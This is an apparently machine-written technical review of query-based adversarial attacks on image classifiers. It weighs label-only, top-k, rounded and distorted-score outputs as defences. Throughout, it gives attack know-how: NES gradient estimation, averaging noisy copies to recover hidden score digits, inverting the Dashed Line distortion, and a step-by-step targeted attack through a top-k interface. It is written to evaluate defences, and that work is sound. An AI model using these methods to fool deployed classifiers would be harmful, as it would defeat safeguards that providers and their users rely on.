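# Label-only, top-k and rounded-score outputs as a defence against query attacks

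## What a classifier can return and what an attacker learns from it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A company that has trained one often keeps it on its own servers and sells access to it. A customer sends a picture, which counts as one query, and gets an answer back. The provider decides whether that answer contains a number for every class, only the name of one class, or something in between. Returning less is a common proposal for protecting a classifier from people who want to fool it, because an outsider who cannot see the model can learn about it only from its answers.

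A neural network first computes a score for each class, usually a probability, so that the scores add up to one. It then returns the class with the highest score as the label, $c(x) = \arg\max_i f(x)_i$, where $f(x)_i$ is the score of class $i$ for input $x$. A small change to the input changes the scores slightly, but the label changes only at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. An attacker who sees the scores can tell that an input is approaching the boundary because the gap between the top two scores shrinks. An attacker who sees only the label can't detect the boundary until an input crosses it.

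### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong label, or a label the attacker chose. An altered picture of a cat, for instance, would still look like a cat to a person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces such examples to 2004 work on spam filters, and dates effective methods against neural networks to 2013. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Targeted attacks are harder, so a defence that does well against them may do much worse against untargeted ones. OWASP's security guide *Input threats* points out that the distinction disappears when there are only two classes, such as "allowed" and "banned".

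The size of a "slight" change has to be stated as a number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ size of a change is the largest change to any one value, and the ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested several defences at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The two measures can differ widely. Shifting every value in a 299-by-299 colour image by 0.05 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.05 but an ℓ2 size of about 26, while changing a single value by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both measures. Papers also scale ℓ2 differently (Athalye and colleagues normalise by the number of pixels), so ℓ2 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

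### One picture in five formats

A hypothetical classifier has five classes: cat, fox, dog, rabbit and raccoon. Someone sends it a photo of a cat, then sends the photo again with some pixels changed too slightly for anyone to notice.

| What the interface returns | Original photo | Slightly changed photo |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | cat 0.6137, fox 0.2418, dog 0.1093, rabbit 0.0271, raccoon 0.0081 | cat 0.6129, fox 0.2427, dog 0.1092, rabbit 0.0271, raccoon 0.0081 |
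| All scores, rounded to one decimal | cat 0.6, fox 0.2, dog 0.1, rabbit 0.0, raccoon 0.0 | no difference |
| Top 2 with scores | cat 0.6137, fox 0.2418 | cat 0.6129, fox 0.2427 |
| Top 2 labels, in order | cat, fox | no difference |
| One label | cat | no difference |

If the classifier returns all scores, the attacker can see that the change lowered the score for "cat" by 0.0008 and raised the score for "fox" by 0.0009. Rounding to one decimal place hides both changes. The top-2 format with scores still shows them, but only for the classes it lists, so an attacker who wants "rabbit" learns nothing about rabbit until it enters the top two. An ordered list of labels without scores reveals even less, but it does change when dog overtakes fox, which may happen well before cat loses first place.

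The order of outputs from most to least revealing is only approximate, because two exact scores can be worth more to an attacker than five rounded ones. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey that sorts 164 attacks by what the attacker can see, makes the related point that a single label with its score reveals more than the label alone.

Commercial services use several of these formats. The AWS reference page for *DetectLabels*, Amazon's image-labelling service, gives the example of a seaside photo labelled lighthouse 98.4629, rock 79.2097 and sea 75.061. The scores do not add up to 100 because one photo can contain all three. The service leaves out labels below 55 percent by default, but this threshold provides no defence because the caller can lower it to zero and receive as many as 1,000 labels.

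Google's image service returns both numerical and rounded scores in the same response. According to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*, ordinary labels carry a score between 0 and 1, while the check for adult or violent content returns one of five levels from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Google's stated reason for using levels is to keep customers' results stable across model upgrades, rather than to hinder attackers.

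Here, "label-only" means that the classifier returns only one label, which many papers call the hard-label setting. *GuidedRay* (2026) defines that setting as one where each query returns the top label and the attacker has no scores, gradients, model parameters or training data. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, use "label-only" more broadly for any ranked list of labels without scores, with the single label as a special case.

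### How an attack uses the scores

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label the cat photo "fox". The small change in the table raised the fox score from 0.2418 to 0.2427, so the attacker keeps it and tries another step in the same direction. In a score-based attack, the attacker repeats this many times, querying nearby pictures to find which changes raise the score and then moving in that direction.

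The systematic version uses finite differences. The attacker queries the model with one pixel value raised by a small amount $h$, queries it again with that value lowered by $h$ from the original, and divides the difference between the two fox scores by $2h$. The result is approximately the slope of the fox score with respect to that value. The slopes for all the values form the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. An attacker who had the model's weights could compute the gradient directly, but an outsider has to estimate it through queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so at two queries per value, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries.

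Ilyas and colleagues avoid most of that cost by changing all the pixels at once. Their method comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of techniques for optimising a function without computing its derivatives. It draws $n$ random directions $u_i$, each one an image-sized block of Gaussian noise, and probes the picture $x$ a small distance $\sigma$ forwards and backwards along each:

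$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y\mid x+\sigma u_i)-P(y\mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here $P(y\mid x)$ is the returned score of the class $y$ the attacker wants. Each bracket holds the difference between two returned scores, and dividing it by $2\sigma$ gives approximately the slope along $u_i$. Multiplying by $u_i$ turns that number back into a direction. If going forwards raised the fox score, the direction counts in favour; if going forwards lowered it, the direction counts against. Any single $u_i$ is nearly all irrelevant noise, but the noise averages out over many draws. (The entries of $u$ are independent with variance one, so the average of $(\nabla P\cdot u)\,u$ is $\nabla P$ itself.)

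The attacker does not need a very good estimate of the gradient. Ilyas and colleagues used a population of 50 and a $\sigma$ of 0.001. At each step they moved every pixel value by a fixed amount according to the sign of the estimate, brought the picture back within the allowed ℓ∞ distance if it had gone outside, and estimated again. They tested this on a standard network for ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs, using 1,000 images, a random target class for each and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2 percent of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, about a forty-sixth of the number needed to estimate one gradient pixel by pixel.

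*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six score-based attacks, which still include NES with the same forward-and-backward pairs. Some of the others search randomly without estimating a gradient. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, describe the general recipe: compute the gap between the top two scores, try a random change, and keep it only if the gap narrows. A random search needs to know only whether the gap went up or down, while NES also uses the amount. This difference matters for any defence that blurs or shifts the scores.

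### "Most likely class" mode

With the interface in the bottom row of the table, NES receives "cat" for the photo and for every forward and backward probe. If the attacker codes "fox" as 1 and anything else as 0, every bracket in the formula is zero, and so is the estimate. The attack then has no direction in which to move from the original photo. This does not establish that the classifier is safe.

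*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes a thought experiment in which a model classifies a picture as 99.9 percent airplane and 0.1 percent cat. A tiny change to the picture slightly changes those numbers, so an attacker can tell which changes favour "cat". If the owner then makes the model return only the most likely class, it returns "airplane" after any tiny change, and the attacker can no longer tell which changes help. But the model still classifies every picture as it did before, so the owner hasn't corrected any errors and has, in the paper's words, "just given the attacker fewer clues" about where they are.

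The argument applies to all five formats in the table because each summarises the same underlying scores and none changes which class ranks first. An adversarial example that an attacker found using full scores therefore works just as well after the provider hides them.

It is less clear what the thought experiment shows about finding new adversarial inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot claim only that if the attacker can guess which inputs are adversarial, those inputs will still fool the model. They then suggest a way to guess, which is to train a substitute model that has a gradient, attack it, and send the resulting inputs to the real target. Only experiments can show how often this works.

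Gradient masking hides the signal an attacker follows without removing the errors it leads to. Defences have done this both deliberately and by accident. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially. One symptom they list is that random sampling around an input finds adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks find none. Another is that an attack succeeds less than 100 percent of the time even with no limit on the size of the change. Unlimited changes can fool any classifier, so an attack that falls short must be malfunctioning.

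Those nine defences were claimed to hold against an attacker who has the model's weights. A provider who hides scores makes a weaker claim, that the defence holds against outsiders who can only send queries. Breaking a masked gradient using the weights does not show that an outsider could do the same. The lesson about testing still applies, which is that the test has to use an attack that needs only what the interface returns. A score-based attack fails against a label-only interface because it lacks the scores it needs, so its failure is no evidence about the classifier.

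The query attack suited to label-only output is a decision-based attack, which uses only the final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) argued for treating these attacks as a separate category because deployed systems rarely reveal scores, though "rarely" may be too strong, since the Amazon and Google services above do. The paper's Boundary Attack starts from a picture the model already gets wrong and works back towards the original. In a targeted attack, each query reveals only whether the model classifies the picture as the target, such as a fox. Because this is so little information, score-based attacks are usually expected to need fewer queries and succeed more often, an expectation Javeri and colleagues repeat.

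### Two claims about restricted output

People who recommend hiding scores tend to conflate two claims, that it prevents attacks and that it makes them harder. OWASP advises providers to limit or hide confidence so that it "cannot be used for attacks that involve optimization", then within a few lines describes the benefit as making attacks "harder, slower, and less reliable". Read literally, the first phrase means only that attackers can't use scores they don't receive, which is trivially true, but a hurried reader will think it means the attacks are prevented. OWASP does warn on the same page that attackers may still estimate confidence by varying an input and watching for changes, that the control can resemble gradient masking, and that providers should test its effect rather than assume it.

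The impossibility claim is that an attacker cannot construct adversarial examples from restricted output. Ilyas and colleagues refuted the general claim in 2018 with a single attack on the same ImageNet network. Using only the top label, they made it return the attacker's chosen label on 90 percent of 100 images, under the same 0.05 limit. A provider could still make the claim about one particular service, but would have to show that no attack on it succeeds.

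The cost claim, that attacks remain possible but take too many queries to be worthwhile, is much more plausible. The median in that label-only experiment was 2.7 million queries, over 200 times the figure with full scores. Ilyas and colleagues quote a commercial price at the time of $2.40 per thousand queries, so one adversarial example would have cost roughly $28 with full scores and $6,500 with labels only. For many purposes $6,500 is prohibitive, but it is the price of one early attack, and a better attack lowers it even if the provider changes nothing. By 2025 NIST was describing recent black-box attacks as typically needing fewer than 1,000 queries, though that figure does not separate targeted from untargeted attacks, or attacks that use scores from those that use only labels. To check a cost claim, readers need to know the attack, goal, perturbation size and success rate behind its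 query count.

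## Testing rounded and altered scores

A provider can keep returning scores but make them less useful to an attacker by rounding them, or by altering them without changing the top-scoring label. Rounding is simpler, and most of its effect on an attack can be calculated.

### What rounding does to a probe

Suppose an attacker uses finite differences to estimate the slope of the target class's score along a direction where the true slope is 0.5. The attacker queries two points, 0.001 either side of the picture, and their scores differ by 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001. This changes the last digit by one if the interface gives scores to three decimals. With two decimals, both queries usually return the same score, so the attacker estimates a slope of zero.

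Rounding does not always hide the difference. The two scores are a tenth of a rounding step apart, so about one pair in ten falls on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. For example, 0.6145 and 0.6155 are rounded to 0.61 and 0.62. The attacker then computes a slope of 0.01 / 0.002 = 5, which is ten times too steep but has the right sign. Averaged with nine pairs that give zero, this yields 0.5, the true slope. The attacker can therefore still estimate the slope, but needs more queries because most pairs show no difference.

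An attacker can save queries by widening the probe. Probes 0.02 either side change the score by 0.02, which is two full steps when scores are rounded to two decimals. The attacker loses some accuracy, because the score doesn't follow a straight line and a wide probe measures the average slope over a longer stretch. But NES needs only a rough direction, and Ilyas and colleagues chose their width of 0.001 for an interface that returned full scores. A failure at that default width mostly reflects the choice of width, so anyone testing rounded scores should run the attack at several widths and report the one that needs the fewest queries.

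### Where the digits disappear

Rounding hides more when the model is confident than when it is near the decision boundary. A network computes a raw number for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes whose logits differ by $m$, the score of the leading class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope with respect to $m$ is $p(1-p)$. That slope is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where $p$ is 0.5, but only about 0.001 where $p$ is 0.999, so the same rounding step covers a much larger change in $m$ there.

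Rounding scores to two decimals gives the most protection at the start of an attack and the least at the end. Every score above 0.995, which corresponds to a logit gap above about 5.3, prints as 1.00. An attacker who starts from a confidently classified photo may therefore see 1.00 after every small change, including the useful ones. Once the gap drops below 5.3, the printed score begins to change, and close to the boundary a change of 0.04 in the gap is enough to shift the second decimal.

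Rounding also hides small changes near zero, where the score of a targeted attacker's chosen class usually starts. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, measured the scores of a standard ImageNet network and found that classes other than the top one averaged 0.0003, which rounds to zero at two or even three decimal places. An attacker who wants a picture of a cat classified as "fox" can get around this by taking larger steps, or by starting from a real picture of a fox, where the fox score is high, and working back towards the cat picture.

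### Recovering the hidden digits

An attacker can estimate a score more precisely than a rounding interface reports it by sending slightly different copies of a picture and averaging the results. Sending identical copies would not help, because the interface would return the same score each time. Suppose the true score is 0.613, which the interface rounds to 0.61, and the attacker adds faint random noise that spreads the score evenly between 0.608 and 0.618. The interface returns 0.62 for the 30 percent of copies that score above 0.615 and 0.61 for the rest, so the returned scores average 0.613.

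An attacker can recover the score to within roughly 0.001 with about 20 queries, and to within 0.0001 with about 2,100, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. Strictly, the attacker recovers the average score in a small neighbourhood of the picture. This makes little difference to the attack because, as Javeri and colleagues point out, gradient estimators like NES already use a smoothed version of the score.

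A single label is the extreme case of rounding. With only two classes, the label is the score rounded to no decimals, so the output has one threshold instead of the hundred it has with two decimals. Averaging over noisy copies of an image still works in principle. If 30 percent of the copies come back as "fox", the attacker can treat that 30 percent as a score, and Aithal and Li describe the label-only version of NES in similar terms. But this works only where the noise carries some copies across the boundary, so the attacker can't start from the original photo.

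### The 2021 rounding experiment

Direct tests of rounding are rare. Aithal and Li ran one as a side experiment in their paper on random noise. They cut a classifier's outputs from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2 bits (256, 16 and 4 levels) and ran targeted attacks on it with two finite-difference methods, ZOO and AutoZOOM. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes.

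| Attack success | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoZOOM, MNIST | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| ZOO, CIFAR-10 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AutoZOOM, CIFAR-10 | 99.89% | 99.89% | 99.89% | 99.89% |

Aithal and Li conclude that rounding does not mitigate the attacks. Their results are useful evidence against the claim that rounding makes attacks impossible, but weak evidence about how many more queries it forces an attacker to make, because the table gives success rates under a limit of 100,000 iterations. The paper reports query counts for attacks on noisy outputs but not on rounded ones, so rounding could have made the attacks take ten times as many queries without changing any figure above.

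Both attacks in the experiment compare the target's score with that of its strongest rival. The experiment left out attacks that use the target's score alone, such as Aithal and Li's version of NES. In an appendix, Aithal and Li say that these attacks do not work under coarse rounding because the estimated slope is so often zero. The experiment also left out ImageNet, where most scores are much closer to zero because there are a thousand classes.

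The 2-bit results are also hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. The paper does not specify the four levels, but if they are evenly spaced, they are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the output changes only when a score crosses 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6. ZOO usually probes 0.0001 either side of an input value, so almost every pair of queries should return identical scores. Yet the success rates barely differ from those at full precision, and in three rows of the table they match exactly. In the same paper, random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth cut ZOO's success on CIFAR-10 from 97 to 21 percent, which makes it stranger that such coarse rounding had so little effect. One possible explanation is that the attack was using unrounded scores.

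The accompanying proof shows that rounding won't randomly reverse the attacker's direction, but not that the attacker has any direction to follow. Aithal and Li treat rounding as noise added to the true score $F$, so the noise in a printed value $Q$ is $Q-F$. The proof uses $F-Q$ instead. With the sign corrected, if both probes round to the same value, the rounding error exactly cancels the change in the target's score.

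The clearest precedent for an attack adapted to rounding is in face recognition. A face-recognition system compares a new picture with a stored record and returns a match score. An attacker can change a picture repeatedly, keeping each change that raises the score, until it resembles the person on record. Adler notes that BioAPI, a biometrics standard, specified rounded match scores to protect against this "hill-climbing", but reports in *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (2004) that the protection fails. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) goes further by working from accept-or-reject answers, the biometric equivalent of a label.

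These attackers had a different goal, since they were reconstructing a stored face and did not have to stay within a small distance of a given picture. The evidence on rounding as a defence against adversarial examples is therefore thin. None of these experiments measures how many extra queries an attacker who has widened the probe needs when scores are rounded to one or two decimals. Providers would most want to know that figure, and any who claim that rounding is secure need to run the test.

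### Random changes to the scores

Some defences alter scores much more than rounding does, while trying to keep the same class in first place. The simplest adds random noise to every score. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) explains why a little noise has a large effect. The attacker divides the difference between two scores by the distance between the probes, so a small distance magnifies the noise.

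In the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives each estimate of the slope an error of about 7, when the slope itself is only 0.5. An attacker who repeats the same queries needs about 800 pairs to reduce the error to 0.25 in that one direction. With probes 0.02 either side, two pairs are enough. Wider probes therefore work against noise as well as rounding, and using only narrow probes is a weak test of a noise defence.

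The published results for noise look very strong. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) kept ZOO's probe at 0.0001 and report that noise can reduce the attack's success to zero. Aithal and Li limited targeted NES to a million queries on ImageNet and cut its success from 100 percent to 20 percent with noise of 0.0001, and to 2 percent with noise of 0.01.

The obvious adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence) is to send the same picture repeatedly and average the answers. Khan and colleagues found that this defeats the noise when the attacker also has the model's weights, but that the defence still substantially reduced the success of an averaging attacker who could only send queries. They argue that averaging leaves some error because the attacker's formula takes the logarithm of each noisy score. This is true if the attacker averages the logarithms,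 but averaging the scores before taking the logarithm avoids the problem, provided the noise averages zero.

Aithal and Li let their attacker repeat each query up to 1,000 times, but against noise of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM's success rose only from 20 to 30 percent. This may be partly because they replaced any negative score with its absolute value. The average of many answers is then about 0.008 whether the true score is 0 or 0.001, so the attacker cannot tell the two apart by repeating the query. They considered wider probes in theory and dismissed them as less accurate, but the countermeasures they report testing are repeated queries and more random directions.

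Noise does much less against random search, which only requires checking whether a change helped. The usual test is the Square attack, a random search that alters square patches of a picture. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran this attack against a defence that adds noise to the logits. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attack still succeeded on 66 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 88 percent of ImageNet images.

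Their own defence, Random Logit Scaling, multiplies all the logits by one random number between 0.5 and 10, drawn anew for each query. This keeps the order of the classes but can change their scores a lot. A two-class score of 0.88 becomes 0.73 with a multiplier of 0.5, and almost 1 with a multiplier of 10. The Square attack's success rate fell from 100 percent to about 60 percent on both datasets. The success rate of SignHunter, which uses only the signs of the gradient, fell from 100 to 19 percent on CIFAR-10.

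Dashtbani and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that averaged ten answers at each step of the Square attack. Averaging raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 40 to 55 percent, with the number of steps fixed at 1,000. A wider range of multipliers, from 0.5 to 1,000, limited this attacker's success rate to 43 percent.

Dividing one logit gap by another is probably a better attack than averaging, because it cancels the random multiplier. If three logits are 5, 3 and 1, the first leads the second by 2 and the third by 4, a ratio of 0.5. A multiplier of 10 turns the gaps into 20 and 40, and the ratio is still 0.5. The ratio falls to zero exactly when the top two logits are equal, so an attacker can minimise it instead of the gap and ignore the randomness. The attack requires only the scaled logits, which Dashtbani and colleagues assume the attacker receives. If the interface returns probabilities,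 their logarithms give the same gaps, except where a large multiplier has pushed a score down to zero, in which case the attacker can repeat the query. This follows from the definition of the defence and is not an experimental result, but a tester should try it first.

### Fixed distortions

Averaging the answers to repeated queries does not help against a defence that always gives the same false answer to the same query. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed such a defence in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, usually shortened to AAA. They wanted customers to keep receiving scores because, they argued, a classifier in real use has to indicate when it may be wrong.

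AAA divides the possible logit gaps between the top two classes into intervals of length 6 and reverses the trend inside each one. In the linear version, a true gap of 5 appears as 1, a gap of 4 as 2 and a gap of 1 as 5. An attacker who narrows the true gap from 5 to 4 sees it widen from 1 to 2 and discards a useful change. A short optimisation then adjusts the logits to produce this false gap while keeping the top score close to a calibrated value. With calibrated scores, about 80 percent of the answers given with 80 percent confidence are right.

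On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a network with AAA still classified 80.59 percent of images correctly after 2,500 queries of the Square attack. With the best earlier defence, which trains the network on adversarial examples, the figure was 67.44 percent.

The linear version fails once the attacker knows about it, because the attacker can keep the changes that appear to weaken the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore added a version in which the false gap rises and falls in a wave, and claimed that it would confuse adaptive attackers too.

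Two groups have since beaten the wave by switching between going down and going up whenever the attack gets stuck. With this tactic, Dashtbani and colleagues raised the success of the Square attack on CIFAR-10 from 45.80 to 81.42 percent. The average successful attack went from 115 queries to 2,946, so AAA still affected the number of queries needed. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found that switching direction reduced one ImageNet network's accuracy under attack from 61.7 to 41.5 percent with the wave, and from 79.9 to 17.5 percent with the linear version.

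Fu and colleagues designed their own defence to mislead an attacker in both directions. It also uses intervals of length 6, but with two formulas for the false gap. For a true gap $L$ between 0 and 6, with their settings, the upper formula gives $1.8+0.7L$ and the lower one gives $1.8-0.3L$. The defence switches between them about every 0.12. As an attacker narrows the true gap from 4.1 to 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8, the interface shows 4.67, 0.60, 4.53 and 0.66. The attacker keeps the picture that scored 0.60 because it appears to have the smallest gap. Every further improvement inside the interval then looks worse, and the attack gets stuck.

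The table below gives the accuracy of one ImageNet network after 2,500 queries of the Square attack, under different rules for which changes the attack keeps. "Annealing" sometimes keeps a change that looks worse, but less often as the attack goes on.

| Rule | No defence | AAA, linear | AAA, wave | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Turning round | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
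| Annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues treat 60.9 percent as their defence's worst case and compare it favourably with the worst cases of other defences. But the annealing attack is weak: it leaves an undefended network with 58.1 percent accuracy, while the standard attack leaves 1.6 percent. Its results are therefore little evidence of how much a good adaptive attack would achieve.

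They also prove that the standard attack has an exponentially small chance of success, even with unlimited queries, if no single step changes the scores much and the starting gap is at least 6. The standard attack succeeded on about 28 percent of images in the table, so in practice these conditions evidently either fail or only barely hold.

An attacker can do better by inverting the formulas. The lower formula always produces a number between 0 and 1.8, and the upper one always produces a number between 1.8 and 6, so anyone who knows the two settings can tell which formula applies, although Fu and colleagues say that the attacker cannot. An output of 4.53 came from the upper formula, so the true gap is (4.53 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 3.9. An output of 0.60 came from the lower formula, so the true gap is (1.8 − 0.60) / 0.3 = 4.0. Higher intervals work the same way after subtracting a multiple of 6.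 The attack works only if the interface returns enough decimals and the attacker knows or can estimate the settings, which a provider could keep secret. None of the tactics in the paper uses this method. A tester facing any fixed distortion should check whether it can be undone before trying cleverer searches.

### Distortion based on the model's own gradient

The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues is harder to undo, because the distortion depends on the model's weights. For each query, the defence computes how the logits respond to changes in the picture. It then searches for false scores whose gradient points away from the true gradient, within a limit on how far the scores may move. If this changes the top-scoring class, the defence restores the original one. The computation adds about 15 percent to the running time. It also requires access to the model's gradients, so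 a company reselling someone else's classifier could not use it.

With a budget of 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the Square attack's success rate from 99 to 31 percent under an ℓ∞ limit and from 88 to 4 percent under an ℓ2 limit. On an ImageNet vision transformer, a newer network design, the success rate under an ℓ∞ limit fell from 98 to 34 percent.

The adaptive tests are less convincing. Javeri and colleagues tried averaging ten answers, which reached 24 percent on the vision transformer, and the turning-round tactic, which reached 30 percent. Neither tactic suits this defence. The defence isn't random, so averaging identical answers only uses up queries, and the turning-round tactic was designed for AAA. The ordinary Square attack had already done better than both, reaching 34 percent, but the paper leaves it out of its "worst case" of 30 percent.

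Their measurements of direction are more informative. On ten ImageNet pictures, the direction implied by the false scores was between 24.5 and 84.4 degrees from the true one, often around 50. On ten CIFAR-10 pictures, the average stayed around 25 to 28 degrees. The defence is meant to push the angle above 90 degrees, where following the false direction would be counterproductive. Below 90 degrees, small steps in that direction still advance the attack.

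A random search taking small steps would misjudge about 28 percent of the changes with an error of 50 degrees, and 15 percent with an error of 27 degrees. That should slow an attack down, but it is not obvious why it would stop one. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles do not prove what causes the lower success rates. With a limit of 1,000 queries, it is impossible to tell an attack that has failed from one that needs 5,000, so repeating the experiment with a higher limit would be more useful than adding another defence to the comparison.

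### How far the scores move

These defences reduce the quality of the scores customers receive. Dashtbani and colleagues measured calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on CIFAR-10. Javeri and colleagues added up the absolute changes to all the scores for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The largest possible total is 2, which occurs when all the probability moves from one class to others.

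| Defence | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 | Average total change, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0 |
| Noise on the logits | 2.6% | 0.26 |
| AAA, wave version | 2.2% | 0.28 |
| Random Logit Scaling | 4.0% | 0.33 |
| Gradient Confusion | not in the comparison | 0.58 |

AAA improves calibration, as Chen and colleagues promised, but calibration is an average over many answers, so individual answers can still mislead. A customer who used the gap between the top two classes' scores to decide which pictures need a human check would rank them in reverse order within each of the linear version's intervals.

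Gradient Confusion changes the scores about twice as much as AAA. Its total change of 0.58 could lower a score from 0.90 to 0.61. That total also exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set, apparently because the defence rescales the scores after applying the limit. The Dashed Line Defense can make comparable changes. With two classes, replacing a logit gap of 4.0 with the defence's false gap of 0.60 lowers the confidence from 98 to 65 percent.

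### The label stays the same

Every change described here preserves the winning label, except for noise strong enough to flip a close decision. Rounding also preserves it, as long as the interface still names the winner when two scores round to the same number. An attacker can therefore ignore the scores and run a decision-based attack, which will proceed exactly as it would against the unprotected model. Fu and colleagues write that their defence "neither helps nor harms" in that setting, and Dashtbani and colleagues say theirs is not effective there.

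Chen and colleagues argue that attackers have little reason to switch to decision-based attacks, which need thousands of queries where score-based ones need dozens. That holds only while the altered scores are still useful to an attacker. The better the distortion works, the sooner an attacker will ignore the scores and use only the labels, so altering scores can't force an attacker to make more queries than a label-only attack needs.

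## Testing top-k outputs

A top-k interface returns exact scores for only the k highest-ranked classes. How much this hinders an attacker depends mostly on whether they need one particular wrong label.

Returning only the top k scores does little to hinder an untargeted attack, which works by lowering the score of the true class. That class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds, so Suya and colleagues point out that untargeted score-based attacks can run on a top-k interface unchanged. An attack that tracks the gap between the top two classes needs k to be at least 2, but with k = 1 it can track the top score instead.

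Top-k outputs seem to stop a targeted attacker. If the interface in the five-class example lists only cat and fox, no tiny change will lift "rabbit" from fourth place to second, so an attacker who wants that label has no score to put into the NES formula. A longer list gives the attacker little help when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so a top-10 list for a correctly classified photo contains only nine of the 999 wrong ones, and a randomly chosen target will be on it less than 1 percent of the time.

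### Starting from a picture of the target

Ilyas and colleagues get round this by starting from a picture that the classifier already puts in the target class. They work back towards the original photo without letting the target drop off the list, so the interface shows the target's score throughout. An attacker who wants the cat photo classified as "rabbit" would proceed as follows:

1. Take a photo that the service labels "rabbit" and bring every pixel value to within 0.5 of its value in the cat photo. A pixel that is 0.9 in the rabbit photo and 0.2 in the cat photo becomes 0.7.
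2. Use NES to estimate which changes raise the rabbit score.
3. Take a step in that direction, staying within the allowed distance of the cat photo. If "rabbit" drops off the list, undo the step and try a shorter one.
4. If a step works, reduce the allowed distance by 0.001 and pull in any pixel that is now outside it. If even the shortest step loses "rabbit", go back to the previous distance and make the next reduction half as large.
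5. Repeat until the allowed distance is 0.05 and "rabbit" is first on the list.

Raising the rabbit score gives the attacker some room, and moving closer to the cat photo uses it up. Each reduction aims for the smallest distance that keeps the target on the list:

$$\epsilon_t=\min \epsilon' \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{rank}\big(y\mid \Pi_{\epsilon'}(x_{t-1})\big)\le k$$

Here $x_{t-1}$ is the current picture, $\Pi_{\epsilon'}$ brings it to within $\epsilon'$ of the original, and the rank is the position of the target class $y$ on the list. (The paper has "less than k", which could never hold for k = 1.)

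The method requires a picture of the target class. One is easy to find for "rabbit", but someone trying to unlock a face-recognition system may not have a photo of any face it accepts. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, raise this problem and start from a plain grey picture, choosing a target from the labels the service returns. Baidu's animal-recognition service, which returned five labels, called the grey picture "non-animal". After 1,500 queries they had pushed that label off the list. They then picked "purple heron", the lowest of the five labels then listed, and needed 2,400 more queries to move it to first place.

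The result is a patterned grey square rather than a slightly altered photo, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. It does show that an attacker who doesn't need a particular target class can pick one from the returned list. Keeping the target on that list takes more queries, though. On an ImageNet network that returned all scores, Du and colleagues needed 1,701 queries on average to turn the grey picture into a given class. When they could see only the top 20, they needed 10,820 to move "whistle" from fifth place to first, partly because they had to take smaller steps. The second figure comes from a single run, so the comparison is rough.

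### Ranked labels without scores

Some services return an ordered list of labels and no numbers. Ilyas and colleagues give photo-tagging apps such as Google Photos as an example. Their attack on this format first turns the target's position into a crude score,

$$R(x)=k-\mathrm{rank}(y\mid x)$$

With three labels on the list, a target in first place gets 2, in second place 1 and in third place 0. This isn't enough for NES, because a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the order as it was. The attacker therefore makes $m$ copies of the picture, adds a different faint random noise to each, and averages their crude scores:

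$$\hat S(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R(x+\mu\,\delta_j)$$

Each entry of $\delta_j$ is a random number between −1 and 1, so no pixel value changes by more than $\mu$. If "rabbit" comes second in 35 of 50 copies and third in the other 15, the average is 0.7. If a small change to the picture puts "rabbit" second in 40 copies, the average rises to 0.8, and the attacker knows that the change helped. The attacker uses this average in place of the hidden probability in the NES formula, and the rest of the attack is the same as before.

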